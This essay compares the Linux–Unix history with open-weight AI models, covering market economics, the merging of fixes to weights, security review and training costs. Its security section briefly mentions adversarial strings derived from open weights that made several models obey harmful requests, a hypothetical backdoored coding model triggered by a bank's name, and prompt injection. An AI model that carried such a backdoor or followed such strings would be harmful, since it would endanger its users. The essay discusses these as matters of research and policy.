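The number *s* is greater than 1 and stands for the faster learning of open source, where users can repair the code themselves. As *y* grows, Windows becomes more valuable and Linux less so. Let *b* be the extra amount that the keenest user would pay for Windows over Linux. Other users care less about the difference, in even steps down to zero, which gives

*q* = 1 − *p* / *b*

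change in *y* = *q* − *s* × (1 − *q*) − *d* × *y*

Suppose that *b* is $40 and *s* is 2. The most profitable price today is $20, at which half of the new users buy and Microsoft earns $10 per potential customer. But before any fading, the lead then changes by 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = −0.5, so Linux catches up and Microsoft can charge less and less. At $8, 80 per cent buy and Microsoft earns only $6.40 per potential customer, but the lead changes by 0.8 − 2 × 0.2 = +0.4 before fading. A company that considers future profits will therefore give up some profit now to keep its lead.

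In the paper's model, faster learning alone therefore never drives Windows out, provided that Windows starts ahead and can sustain its lead. Microsoft can always win enough new users at some price above zero. If *s* were 9, it would need more than 90 per cent of them, which it could get by charging less than $4. Casadesus-Masanell and Ghemawat conclude that, unlike a crowd of volunteers, a company can give up profit for market position.

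Windows loses under other conditions. Its accumulated influence could not exceed 1/*d*, even if every new user chose it. If past use fades so quickly that this maximum is too small to make Windows as valuable as Linux, Microsoft must eventually leave the market. A group of users who refuse Windows at any price can have the same effect if Linux improves quickly enough with use. For example, if 10 per cent refuse and *s* is 20, giving Windows away still changes the lead by 0.9 − 20 × 0.1 = −1.1. Continuing development costs also make exit more likely, because low prices may not cover them.

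Some of the less obvious predictions have a little support in data. Pirated copies of Windows should hurt Linux, because they add to the number of Windows users and remove Linux's price advantage. Across 45 countries in 2001, Linux sold less relative to Windows where piracy was higher, but the relationship was weak and could plausibly be due to chance. In a sample of 22 countries, Linux did better where public bodies promoted open source. That result is statistically stronger but hard to interpret, because governments may have promoted Linux where it already had many users.

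Casadesus-Masanell and Ghemawat did not apply their model to Unix, but it may explain why the Unix makers were easier to beat. Linux did nearly the same job and ran much of the same software, so *b* was small from the start. If *b* is $2 instead of $40, the prices that would hold Linux back earn almost nothing. Each Unix maker also had its own system to defend and could not set prices for the others. In an earlier model by the economist Bitzer, which Casadesus-Masanell and Ghemawat summarise, the more alike the free and paid products are, the more likely competition is to push prices below what the paid developer needs to continue.

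### How accurate is the executives' version?

Zuckerberg is right that price and the freedom to change the code helped Linux. But he leaves out three reasons for Unix's fall that have little to do with open code: cheap PC hardware, existing Unix software, and the proprietary system that grew alongside Linux.

LeCun dated the end of the old proprietary machines to the early 2000s, but Datamation reported an IDC estimate that Unix would take 39.6 per cent of server revenue in 2004, more than Windows. The companies he listed also fared differently from one another. Dell's server sales exceeded Sun's in 2007, at $6.15 billion against $5.86 billion. Hewlett-Packard made its own Unix, but it also led sales of Linux servers in the second quarter of 2003, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *IDC Server Market Ends Nine-Quarter Skid* (2003). IDC's *Worldwide Server Market Revenues Decline 4.8%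 in Second Quarter* (2012) shows that Hewlett-Packard and IBM were still the two largest server makers in 2012, with about 29 per cent of revenue each.

Sun fits LeCun's story best, because it depended most on selling its own Unix machines, and Oracle had bought it by 2010. Dell, by contrast, was the world's largest branded server maker in the third quarter of 2025, according to Seminara and Fernandez (2025). Several companies that had tied a Unix to their own hardware went on to sell something else.

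Kelkar instead questions who gained, arguing that the free software movement set out to free computer users but ended up freeing developers. West and Dedrick's account of early adopters is consistent with this, since they found that open code reduced dependence on vendors for users with the necessary technical skills. A company without programmers got a cheaper system and a choice of suppliers, but it still needed a supplier.

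### Conditions behind the Linux outcome

The success of Linux on servers depended on several conditions, and AI may meet some of them and not others.

1. The free product could do the same job, and customers could bring their programs and skills with them at little cost. On desktops they could not, and Linux stayed marginal.
2. It ran well on cheap, standard hardware that many companies sold. That hardware no longer dominates spending: Stolarski, Seminara and Fernandez (2026) report that servers without x86 processors took 44.8 per cent of revenue in the second quarter of 2026, amid heavy investment in AI.
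3. Demand was growing quickly for a new use, the web, in which many buyers had nothing to replace.
4. The paid suppliers were divided and had little advantage in quality to defend. A supplier with a clear lead can cut its prices to keep it, as Microsoft does in the model, if its income still covers its development costs.
5. Skilled users could improve the product, and their improvements went into a version that everyone shared. Copyleft may have encouraged this, but the evidence that it was necessary is thin.
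6. Established companies adapted their own products to Linux and sold the support that cautious buyers wanted. They did so after Linux had already found many users without them.

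## Can outsiders improve model weights as programmers improve source code?

People who download a model's weights can improve their own copies, sometimes a great deal, but they have no routine way to combine their improvements into one better model for everyone. Linux programmers have been able to do this with their code since the 1990s. An open-weight model can therefore be useful to outsiders without improving through their work as Linux did.

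### From a fault to a shared repair

Suppose a laptop running Linux loses its sound whenever it wakes from sleep. A programmer who owns one finds a line in the sound chip's code that sends the chip the wrong setting, corrects it, recompiles the kernel and checks that the sound returns. She then sends a patch, a short text listing the lines to remove and add, to the maintainer of that part of the kernel. The maintainer can read the patch, ask for changes and accept it, and later releases of Linux then include the repair for everyone with the same laptop. If someone else sends a patch for a wireless fault, it changes different lines, so the maintainers can usually accept both.

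Suppose a hospital uses an open-weight model to summarise patients' notes, and some summaries list a drug as a current medicine when the notes say the patient is allergic to it. The hospital can reproduce the error, but no line in the weights deals with allergies. The cause may be mislabelled examples in training data that the hospital has never seen, or something the developer did in fine-tuning. The hospital can still write 500 correct summaries, fine-tune its copy on them and test the result on new notes. Even if the allergy error disappears, the hospital has to check that the model hasn't become worse at something else, because the same weights produce all its other answers.

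The hospital could publish its repaired weights, and a second hospital could use them in place of the originals. But if the second hospital has already fine-tuned its own copy to stop the model confusing dates, it can't simply copy the allergy repair across. The flat-price formula from the first section, with weights of 2,000 per square metre and 5,000 per room, shows why. Ana finds a large flat that the formula prices too low and fine-tunes her copy until the price is right. Ben does the same for a flat with many rooms. The table gives the prices after each repair and after combining the repairs in three ways.

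| Weights (per square metre, per room) | Ana's flat: 120 m², 3 rooms, sold for 279,000 | Ben's flat: 60 m², 4 rooms, sold for 160,000 | First flat: 50 m², 2 rooms, sold for 110,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: 2,000 and 5,000 | 255,000 | 140,000 | 110,000 |
| Ana's: 2,200 and 5,000 | 279,000 | 152,000 | 120,000 |
| Ben's: 2,000 and 10,000 | 270,000 | 160,000 | 120,000 |
| Both changes added: 2,200 and 10,000 | 294,000 | 172,000 | 130,000 |
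| Average of the two: 2,100 and 7,500 | 274,500 | 156,000 | 120,000 |
| Trained on both sales: 2,120 and 8,200 | 279,000 | 160,000 | 122,400 |

Adding the two changes makes every price too high. Averaging them works better, bringing the prices of Ana's and Ben's flats closer to what they sold for than they were at first, but neither price is exactly right. Training on the two sales together gets both right, but it requires Ana and Ben to share their sales records and not just their weights. All three methods also make the price of the first flat wrong, and neither Ana nor Ben would notice without the original training data. A real model has billions of weights, so it can fit many more examples at once. But each weight still affects many answers, and outsiders lack most of the examples that would reveal the damage.

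Outsiders would therefore do better to contribute examples than altered weights. Developers could collect corrections from thousands of users and train the next version on all of them. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) says this seldom happens. The companies that host open models each keep their own records of how people use them, and unclear copyright makes sharing data risky. The hospital would also have trouble sharing its best examples because they are confidential.

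### What people can do with weights

Weights are nevertheless much more useful than the executable of an ordinary program. Their simplest use is to run the model privately. The hospital can keep its patients' notes on its own machines and keep using the same version for as long as it likes. Small models run offline on a phone. Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, describes farmers in East Africa who point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a signal.

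Fine-tuning is cheaper than the size of a large model suggests. A language model stores its weights in large grids, and one grid of 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers. Low-rank adaptation, a common method of fine-tuning, leaves this grid *W* as it is and trains two thin ones, *B* with 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and *A* with 8 rows and 4,096 columns. The adapted model then uses

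*W* + *B* × *A*

The two thin grids together contain 65,536 numbers, 1/256 as many as *W*. People can share them as a small file for others to add to the same model, which is the closest equivalent to a patch for weights. However, two such files can interfere with each other, as Ana's and Ben's changes do, and a file made for one model generally won't work with its successor.

Users can also compress a model by storing each weight less precisely. At 16 bits each, 70 billion weights take up 140 gigabytes. At 4 bits they take up 35, which fits on much cheaper hardware, though the model usually loses some accuracy. Users can also merge several fine-tuned copies of one model, for instance by averaging their weights. The merged model sometimes keeps most of the skills of each copy, but users have to test it to be sure. Another technique is distillation, which trains a smaller model on the outputs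 of a larger one. People can do this through a paid service too, but those who have the weights can produce as many outputs as their computers allow and record the probability the model gives to every possible next word.

Finally, researchers can study what happens inside the model, a field known as interpretability. They can record which internal units respond to a question about allergies, switch some of them off and see how the answer changes. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) says that this work requires full or nearly full access to a model, whereas researchers can do much of their other testing by sending it prompts.

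These freedoms are real because people can exercise them without asking the developer each time. One of them, the freedom to modify the weights, has something in common with access to source code. Programmers repair an ordinary program by editing its source code rather than the executable, but AI developers work directly on finished weights when they fine-tune a general model to follow instructions. An outsider who wants to make that kind of change starts from the same weights as the developer, though usually without the developer's data. To change what the model learned in pre-training, however, the developer can go back to the data and training code, which the outsider can't access.

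### The critics' case

Seger and colleagues call the difference between open-source software and open-source AI a "disanalogy". Part of the disanalogy is that no single part of a model is equivalent to source code. They also argue that the benefits of open-source software won't carry over automatically to the most advanced models. They accept that Linux gained a great deal from its community, which developed it quickly, maintained it cheaply and adapted it to individual needs without lowering its quality. They then ask which kinds of progress in AI would benefit similarly.

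Seger and colleagues answer that openness helps most with finding new uses for a model and building it into other products. It helps less with making the best models more capable, because that takes money, chips, data and specialists that few organisations have. The forecast that open models will win depends largely on this second kind of progress. Open-weight models have come much closer to the best closed ones since 2023, but *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes much of that progress to new models from companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. Those models were not made by merging outsiders' fixes, so their success does little to contradict Seger and colleagues.

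The January 2025 *International AI Safety Report* makes a less flattering comparison. Its table of ways to release a model gives a familiar software example for each. The table pairs open-weight models with proprietary desktop programs such as Microsoft Word, and pairs only models released with their data and code, without restrictions on use, with Firefox and Linux. The 2026 edition has nearly the same table but leaves out the software examples. The comparison with Word is fair about what outsiders can learn, since people can run either one without seeing how it was made, but it understates what they can change. Many people have retrained open-weight models for new languages and published the results, which customers can't do with Word.

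Robin Li, the chief executive of the Chinese internet company Baidu, questioned the comparison in an internal speech on 11 April 2024. *Open-Source AI Models Are Relatively Insignificant, Baidu’s Li Says* (Liu, 2024) reported him saying that Meta encourages people to contribute data and code to Llama but remains its main developer, so Llama is "not a co-developed product". In a machine translation published by Futu, he says that open models, unlike Linux and Android, are not a case of everyone gathering firewood. TechNode reported that he also objected that openness does not explain why the parameters, or weights, "are the way they are".

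Li's point about co-development holds for Linux, but Android is a poor example of it, because Google leads Android's development much as Meta leads Llama's. Li also argued in his speech that closed models were better and cheaper to run, a claim that has held up poorly. The same month as Li's speech, Zhou Hongyi, who runs the Chinese security firm 360, called claims that open models were inferior "nonsense", according to Caixin's *China Debates Pros and Cons of Open-Source AI Models* (2024). But an open model can be excellent even if its users didn't help build it, so Zhou's reply doesn't address co-development.

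Dario Amodei made a similar argument on the Big Technology podcast on 30 July 2025. In the transcript published by The Singju Post, he says that open source does not work the same way in AI as elsewhere, mainly because "we can't see inside the model". He adds that many of the usual benefits of having many people build on one another's work don't carry over in quite the same way. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang* (Lichtenberg, 2025) presents the argument as a claim that there can be no open-source development of AI as it is currently built, which is stronger than anything he says in this part of the transcript.

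When Amodei called open source a "red herring", he was talking about competition. He said that when a rival releases a model, he asks whether it is good, not whether it is open, and that someone has to pay to run it either way. On the podcast Cheeky Pint in August 2025, John Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe, suggested that people with the weights can't produce a "trivially different version" of a model. Amodei agreed and called the analogy with earlier technologies "only partial". He also acknowledged that people can fine-tune open weights, and said that closed developers increasingly offer fine-tuning through their own services.

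Collison's phrase is wrong if taken literally. Anybody can change a few weights, and a short round of fine-tuning will produce a slightly different model. But people can't choose one small change in behaviour, make exactly that change and know that everything else will stay the same. Programmers can't always be sure of this with source code either, since a correction in one place sometimes breaks something elsewhere, but they can read the surrounding code to see what depends on the line they are changing.

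Li and Amodei both ran companies that sold closed models, although Baidu later released open ones. Their commercial interest is a reason to check their claims, but people who want more openness make the same technical point. Tan and colleagues, who argue for public investment in open AI, write that "source" once meant the complete blueprint and that open weights are "only the finished artifact".

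### Models released with their data

The Open Source Initiative released the Open Source AI Definition in October 2024 in an attempt to specify what the complete blueprint for a model would be. The definition requires code and information about the data, as well as weights, to give people the four freedoms to use, study, modify and share a system without asking permission. The Initiative's statement *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (September 2026) welcomes open-weight models because users can choose who hosts them and adapt them to their own data. But it says these models give people only some of the four freedoms, and those only to a degree. People who have only the weights can't fully study why a model gave a certain answer, and they can modify it only in limited ways.

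Few well-known developers meet that standard. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that none of the sixteen notable open releases checked in August 2026 came with the data recipe that the Initiative asks for. (The ten criteria printed beside this count come from the Initiative's older definition of open-source software, which doesn't cover training data.) Half of the ten most-used models in Mozilla's report carry licences that the Initiative approves, according to the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*. But even a permissive licence doesn't fill the gap, because it can only give people rights to what the developer has released. Some licences also restrict uses that the weights would otherwise allow. Seger and colleagues point out that Meta's licence for Llama 2 prohibited using the model's outputs to train other language models.

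Several research groups do release everything. OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, comes with its training data, code and checkpoints (copies of the weights saved at different stages of training). The Open Source Initiative describes a study in which researchers inserted new information into OLMo's training data and then tracked how the model memorised and forgot it. They could not have run this experiment with the final weights alone, and a detailed description of the data might not have been enough either, so OLMo offers more than the definition requires. Apertus, the Swiss national model, is another example. According to Mozilla's Krikorian, a public consortium trained it on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and training code.

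Fully open models are the best reply to the critics, because they restore something close to the Linux process. In the hospital's case, a researcher could search the training data for passages that confuse allergies with prescriptions, correct them and submit the corrections. Data and training code are files that people can read, compare and merge, so one project could combine her corrections with other people's. Testing remains the main difference. The programmer with the silent laptop could test her repair the same day on her own machine, but a full test of changed training data requires retraining the model, which is very expensive if the model is large. Researchers can try the change on a small model first, but it may not have the same effect on a large one.

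Another reply is that people don't need a shared model to benefit. Hugging Face hosts many derivative models, which people have made by fine-tuning, merging or compressing existing ones, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions models adapted to minority languages, legal drafting and medical notes. This is a good argument for releasing weights. But most derivatives resemble forks, because they are separate copies whose improvements don't normally return to the original. A hundred hospitals could each correct the same mistake in their own copies, and the developer's next version could still make it. Derivatives can affect the next version indirectly. Seger and colleagues note that a company can build outsiders' discoveries into its own later products, and closed developers can learn from the same discoveries.

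### Do more reviewers make AI more secure?

LeCun and Zuckerberg say that open systems are safer because more people look for their faults. Nvidia told Lichtenberg in 2025 that lobbying against open source would make AI "less safe and secure". The claim is also common outside American companies. The Chinese journal article *人工智能时代的开源与闭源技术模式探讨*, on open and closed technology models in the age of AI, says that openness about source code, parameters and the training process lets a community find and repair weaknesses quickly. But most open-weight developers disclose the parameters and say much less about the training process, so only part of this argument applies to them.

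The claim is true only if people find the faults and somebody can repair them. Finding them can take a long time even in open-source software. A serious flaw known as Heartbleed sat in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, for about two years before anyone reported it in 2014. The repair, though, was a few lines of code. With models, people can often demonstrate in minutes a fault that the developer can't fully remove in months.

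Access to weights does help people find faults. With the weights, testers can calculate how each small change to a prompt would affect the answer, instead of guessing. Seger and colleagues describe how researchers did this with two open models, Vicuna and Llama 2, to generate strings of characters that made the models obey harmful requests. The same strings worked on the closed models GPT-4, Bard and Claude, so the research exposed a weakness in models that outsiders could not inspect, but it also gave attackers the method. Testers can also fine-tune open weights to check for dangerous abilities that ordinary prompts don't bring out.

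Open weights also make results easier to check, because a second team can repeat a test on exactly the same file. Tan and colleagues explain that researchers who test a closed model through its developer's service often can't confirm which version they are testing or whether customers use the same one. The developer can also withdraw their access. Seger and colleagues cite researchers who wanted to measure the effect of one kind of fine-tuning but left out a comparison between two families of OpenAI models, because they couldn't tell whether the models differed in other ways too.

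Testing can't establish that a model has no serious faults. Suppose someone has trained a coding model to leave a security hole whenever the request mentions a particular bank. In source code, this would be a written condition that a careful reviewer might find. In a model, it would be spread over many weights, and testers might never mention the right bank. Amodei writes on his website that because models are opaque, it is hard to find definitive evidence of dangers such as deception, and so hard to know how dangerous the models are. Tan and colleagues argue that without the data and the training methods, outsiders can't verify a developer's safety claims and can only observe how the model behaves.

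Adding more reviewers doesn't always help much. When OpenAI offered prizes for reports of safety problems in ChatGPT, it received more than 1,500 submissions, but according to Seger and colleagues, the submissions seemed to reveal few problems that the company's own testers had missed. The participants didn't have the model's weights, so the result may mean that large numbers of reviewers add little or that these reviewers needed better access.

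The comparison with Linux is weakest on repairs. Seger and colleagues give several reasons why fixes for models tend to be imperfect. Researchers often can't identify the source of a failure inside the model. Some faults, such as bias, come from training data that nobody can clean completely. And a language model can't reliably distinguish its user's instructions from hostile ones hidden in a document it is reading, so there may be no single error to correct. Even when a fix is known, outsiders may not be able to apply it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research in which removing harmful examples from the training data protected a model against malicious fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after training. Only someone who can retrain the model can use that method.

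Both editions of the report note that a developer can use outsiders' findings to make its next model safer, but the developer of an open model can't make everyone replace the copies they already have. When outsiders find a fault in a closed model, the developer can change the version that all its customers use, although customers have to trust it to do so. The July 2026 letter supporting open weights claims that they make safeguards easier to develop. In his statement for Anthropic that month, Amodei said this wasn't necessarily true and the opposite was at least as likely. He wants developers to settle such questions by testing each model before release. He gave no evidence about how quickly anyone repairs open or closed models, and neither LeCun nor Zuckerberg has given any in arguing the opposite.

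The claim about many reviewers works best for the ordinary software around a model. Seger and colleagues distinguish complex safety problems from discrete bugs, such as a broken login check or a leak of users' data. Programmers can fix these bugs in the code and submit the fixes, as they do with Linux. But a developer can publish this software while keeping the model's weights private, so this benefit doesn't depend on open weights.

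## Who pays to train the next open model?

Companies have paid to train most of the strongest open-weight models. Linux was also expensive to develop, and rewriting it from scratch would probably cost more than many training runs. But thousands of people and companies could share that expense without a joint budget, because each could build on the patches already accepted into the kernel. A new model usually needs one long training run, which somebody has to fund before anyone knows how good the model will be.

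### What Linux cost

In 2008 the Linux Foundation estimated that writing the kernel from scratch would cost about $1.4 billion, and that writing everything in Fedora 9, a complete distribution, would cost $10.8 billion. It counted the lines of source code and used a standard formula to convert them into years of work. The kernel's 6.8 million lines came to about 7,500 years, which the Foundation priced at an average salary of about $75,700, multiplied by 2.4 for overheads:

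7,500 × $75,700 × 2.4 ≈ $1.4 billion

This is a replacement cost, meaning what a company would have to pay its own staff to write the same amount of code, rather than what anyone actually spent on Linux. The formula also undercounts work that produces few lines of code, such as reviewing other people's patches or spending a week on a bug with a one-line fix. The kernel is several times larger than it was in 2008, so the same method would now give a much higher figure.

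The Foundation also counted more than 15,000 developers who contributed to the kernel between 2005 and 2017. By then employers paid for most of the work, but each had to fund only a small share. The programmer who repaired her laptop's sound needed only the laptop and some free time. A group that forks Linux starts with all the earlier work and pays only for its own changes.

Anyone who copies a model's weights benefits from everything the developer spent on them, but that benefit may not carry over to the next generation. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, 2024) describes how Meta trained a new, larger network instead of adding to the weights of Llama 2. The largest version took almost 50 times as much computing to train as the largest Llama 2. Meta did keep much of the older design, and it used Llama 2 to help judge which web pages were good enough to train on.

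### A training run from 2024

The largest Llama 3.1 model shows how to estimate the cost of a run. *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data, gives the standard approximation:

training operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

Tokens are the words and parts of words that a model reads. For each token, each weight takes part in about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, when the model makes its prediction. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. Llama 3.1 has 405 billion weights, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

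6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations

Meta reports the same total. It used up to 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, and each performed about 400 trillion operations a second during the main stage. At that speed, the training would take about 26 million GPU-hours, or 67 days with all the chips running without interruption. But during one 54-day period, faulty GPUs interrupted the training 148 times, and faults in their memory interrupted it another 72 times.

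The model card from Meta lists 39.3 million GPU-hours for the three Llama 3.1 models together, of which the largest took 30.84 million. If an H100 costs $2 an hour to rent, the bill for the largest model is

30.84 million × $2 ≈ $62 million

At $3 per GPU-hour, the training run would cost $93 million. That figure excludes staff, data collection, failed runs and earlier experiments. The hourly price covers some of the cost of chips and buildings, but somebody has to buy them first. At an assumed $30,000 each, 16,384 GPUs cost about $490 million.

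Even so, $62 million is less than a twentieth of the Linux Foundation's estimate for the kernel. The two figures cover different things, but they suggest that the total cost isn't the main obstacle. Linux was useful to some people in 1992, when very little of the eventual work had been done, and its users then paid for improvements they needed themselves. Someone who can pay for only one per cent of a training run can't make a correspondingly small but useful addition to Llama.

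Small contributors can help with the research before a large training run. Meta chose the size of its model by first training many small ones, each with at most 10²² operations. At the speed and price above, the most expensive of these would cost about $14,000. The results suggested that 402 billion weights would suit Meta's budget. University groups can afford experiments like these. If they publish the results, other developers can build on them much as programmers build on patches, but somebody still has to pay for the large run.

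### Costs since 2024

The table applies Llama's speed and the $2 price to later models. Newer chips and different designs change both, so the table compares amounts of computing rather than what each developer paid.

| Model | Access | Training operations | GPU-hours at Llama's speed | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | Open-weight | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 26 million | $53 million |
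| Qwen3-8B (2025) | Open-weight | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 1.2 million | $2.4 million |
| Trinity Large (2026) | Open-weight | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 0.9 million | $1.8 million |
| Most Claude models released in 2026 | Closed | Under 10²⁶ | Under 69 million | Under $140 million |

The figures for Qwen3 and Trinity come from *ÜberWeb*. Trinity Large has 400 billion weights, about as many as Llama, but it uses only 13 billion of them for each token because it is a mixture of experts, a design that sends each token through a few specialised parts of the network. The number of operations depends on the weights in use, so Trinity needed about a thirtieth of the operations that Llama did. The best-known example of cheap training is DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight mixture-of-experts model from December 2024. DeepSeek reported 2.8 million GPU-hours, or $5.6 million at $2 an hour, and said that this left out its earlier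 research and experiments.

The Claude figure comes from *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published on 4 December 2026. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), he wrote that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 models, including some that set new records, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. That limit is only 2.6 times what Meta used for Llama 3.1, which gives reason to doubt that each new frontier model needs a far larger training run than the last.

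"Most" allows exceptions. In the discussion under *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the commenter Vladimir Nesov notes that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more. He guesses, as an outsider, that Fable 5 used about 3 × 10²⁶ operations.

Kaplan also says that computing power is still perhaps the most important resource for AI research. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on his article, explains that developers need a lot of it for experiments, for generating training data and for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and a program rewards its successes. According to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The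 quarterly total covers more than training, and much of it may go on answering customers' questions, but a $140 million training run would be about 1.4 per cent of it. An organisation that could pay for one such run might still be unable to pay for the experiments needed to decide what to run.

### Every answer uses a chip

Linux and model weights both cost almost nothing to copy. The Linux kernel uses only a small part of a computer's capacity, but a large model is expensive to run because the chips must perform billions of operations for every token.

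Llama's 405 billion weights take up 810 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits each, but a server with eight H100s has only 640 gigabytes of memory. Willison, in *Introducing Llama 3.1*, quotes Meta's explanation that it stored the weights at 8 bits so that the model would fit on one server. NVIDIA measured the model's speed on a server with eight newer H200 chips. The server produced about 400 tokens a second with prompts of 2,048 tokens and answers of 128, and about 50 tokens a second with prompts of 120,000 tokens (about the length of a book) and answers of 2,048.

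If each chip again costs $2 an hour, the server costs $16 an hour. A short answer then uses about 0.14 cents of server time, and a long answer about a long document uses 18 cents. These are best-case figures because Nvidia measured a server that was always busy. A hospital that rents its own server all year pays about $140,000 however many questions its doctors ask. A company that hosts the model for many customers can keep the server busy and charge each of them less.

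Developers of closed models also pay to run them, so running costs don't by themselves favour closed models. But they do weaken the comparison with free software. Tan and colleagues compare open models to a library that is open to everyone but so large that readers can't find a book without hiring a private guide, so only people who can pay for one get much use from it. Small models that run on a phone or laptop avoid most of this problem, if they are good enough for the task.

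Chips and software are improving quickly. Jason Li estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in one year, while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6 times (*AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*). This should make each answer cheaper to produce, though users may want longer answers and more of them.

### Using work that somebody else has paid for

The simplest way to avoid the cost of pre-training is to start from released weights. The original developer has already paid for most of the computing, and whoever adapts the model pays for the rest. Many models have been made this way, and later training can substantially improve the original. 机器之心 reports Kaplan's data on Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, which were almost equally good at predicting text after pre-training but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5 on Anthropic's internal index of ability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and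 o3 were also nearly equal after pre-training but scored 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

These results suggest that outsiders could greatly improve an open model without repeating its pre-training. They would still need money and specialists, since 机器之心 says that Anthropic maintains thousands of environments in which its models practise tasks. They would also need a strong model to start from. The ATOM Project, an American campaign for open models, found that Llama's share of new derivative models on Hugging Face fell from nearly 50 per cent in autumn 2024 to 15 per cent in 2025, while the share of Alibaba's Qwen models rose above 40 per cent. People who adapt models can therefore change suppliers quite easily, but they still rely on some company to train the next good base model.

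A company can use distillation to get some of the benefit of another developer's training, even when that developer keeps the weights. Suppose the company buys a million worked solutions of 2,000 tokens each from a closed model, at $10 per million tokens. The solutions cost $20,000. Training a model with 70 billion weights on them takes 8.4 × 10²⁰ operations, which costs about $1,200 at Llama's training speed and $2 per GPU-hour. But the company must already have a pre-trained model of that size. Pre-training the 70-billion-weight Llama 3.1 model took about 7 million GPU-hours, or $14 million at the same price. Distillation is cheap partly because somebody has already paid to train both the closed model and the model that learns from it.

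The dispute over distillation is mainly about permission. Tan and colleagues note that OpenAI's terms forbid customers to use its models' outputs to develop competing models. Meta, by contrast, changed Llama's licence in July 2024 to let developers improve other models with Llama's outputs. The July 2026 accusation against Moonshot concerned a closed model. A closed developer has reason to object, because it pays for the research and a rival gets part of the result by paying only for answers. However, a ban is hard to enforce without limiting legitimate use, because researchers and customers also ask for large numbers of answers. Tan and colleagues warn that restrictive terms can hinder independent testing.

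Linux is a partial precedent for distillation, since its programmers also imitated a rival's product and nobody now thinks less of it for that. But they had a public standard to work from and could keep improving Linux without Unix. A developer that relies on distillation needs a better teacher model each time it wants to catch up again. Reinforcement learning may let its model surpass the teacher on some tasks, but the developer then has to pay for that computing itself. If closed developers stopped training better models, or stopped selling access to them, distillation would become much less useful.

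Developers can make training cheaper without anyone's permission. They still supply all the computing but need less of it, as was the case with Trinity and DeepSeek-V3. This is probably the most helpful development for open models, because it lets more organisations train a strong model from scratch. But closed developers can use the same savings to train better models, so cheaper training doesn't determine who will lead.

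### Sharing the bill

Project Tapestry would spread the cost of a training run among many participants. The AI Alliance, a nonprofit coalition of more than 200 organisations, runs the project, with LeCun as chief science adviser. Participants would keep their data and combine only their weights, over many rounds.

The flat-price formula shows why repeated rounds matter. Averaging Ana's and Ben's repaired weights once left both of their flats slightly underpriced. Suppose that they start again from the average, that each corrects the same weight as before, and that they average the results again:

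| Round | Shared weights (per square metre, per room) | Ana's flat, sold for 279,000 | Ben's flat, sold for 160,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2,000 and 5,000 | 255,000 | 140,000 |
| 1 | 2,100 and 7,500 | 274,500 | 156,000 |
| 2 | 2,119 and 8,000 | 278,250 | 159,125 |
| 3 | 2,122 and 8,109 | 278,953 | 159,750 |

Further rounds bring the weights to 2,120 and 8,200, the same values as training on both sales together would give. Neither Ana nor Ben has to reveal a sale price. If the method works as well for large models, it would remove one of the obstacles to combining outsiders' work, but only for people who train together from an agreed starting point.

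The difficulty is the amount of data Tapestry's participants would have to exchange. Sending 405 billion weights over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection takes almost 11 minutes. Meta's GPUs combined their results after every training step, over links 40 times as fast. A run like Llama's has about a million steps, so exchanging all the weights after every step over the slower connection would take about 20 years. Tapestry's participants would therefore have to train for many steps between exchanges, and their copies of the model would drift apart in the meantime. They would also need as much computing in total as a single developer, and probably more.

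In the keynote that Belshaw transcribed, LeCun says that participants provide the resources and that anyone can sign up through the project's code repository. People from Europe, the Emirates, India, Kazakhstan, Vietnam, Japan and Korea attended the workshop in May 2026, along with IBM, Nvidia, AMD and Intel. When the AI Alliance announced the project, it had not yet built the training platform, and LeCun did not point to a finished model in June. He asked governments to give their universities and companies an incentive to take part. Those universities and companies may well need one, since a country that contributes nothing could still download the finished model.

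Nvidia's Nemotron Coalition has a less ambitious division of labour. Nvidia's *The Future of AI Is Open and Proprietary* (Briski) describes it as a group of AI developers that will share expertise, data and computing. Mistral and Nvidia are to develop the first base model together, which is the hardest part of the work to divide. The other members will contribute data, tests and specialist knowledge for its later training, which is easier to share. Nvidia plans to base its next open Nemotron models on the result. Developers have downloaded earlier Nemotron models more than 45 million times, but those came from Nvidia rather than the coalition. Everyone else depends on Nvidia and Mistral continuing to find the arrangement worthwhile.

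Tan and colleagues want governments to cover more of the cost, including data, post-training and running the models as well as pre-training. They also want publicly accountable institutions to maintain the results. Their best evidence comes from specialised models such as CLAP, which links sounds to written descriptions and was trained by the nonprofit LAION on public supercomputers. In January 2026, people were downloading CLAP 14 million times a month, compared with 6 million for the smallest Llama 3.1 model and 170,000 for a small version of the fully open OLMo.

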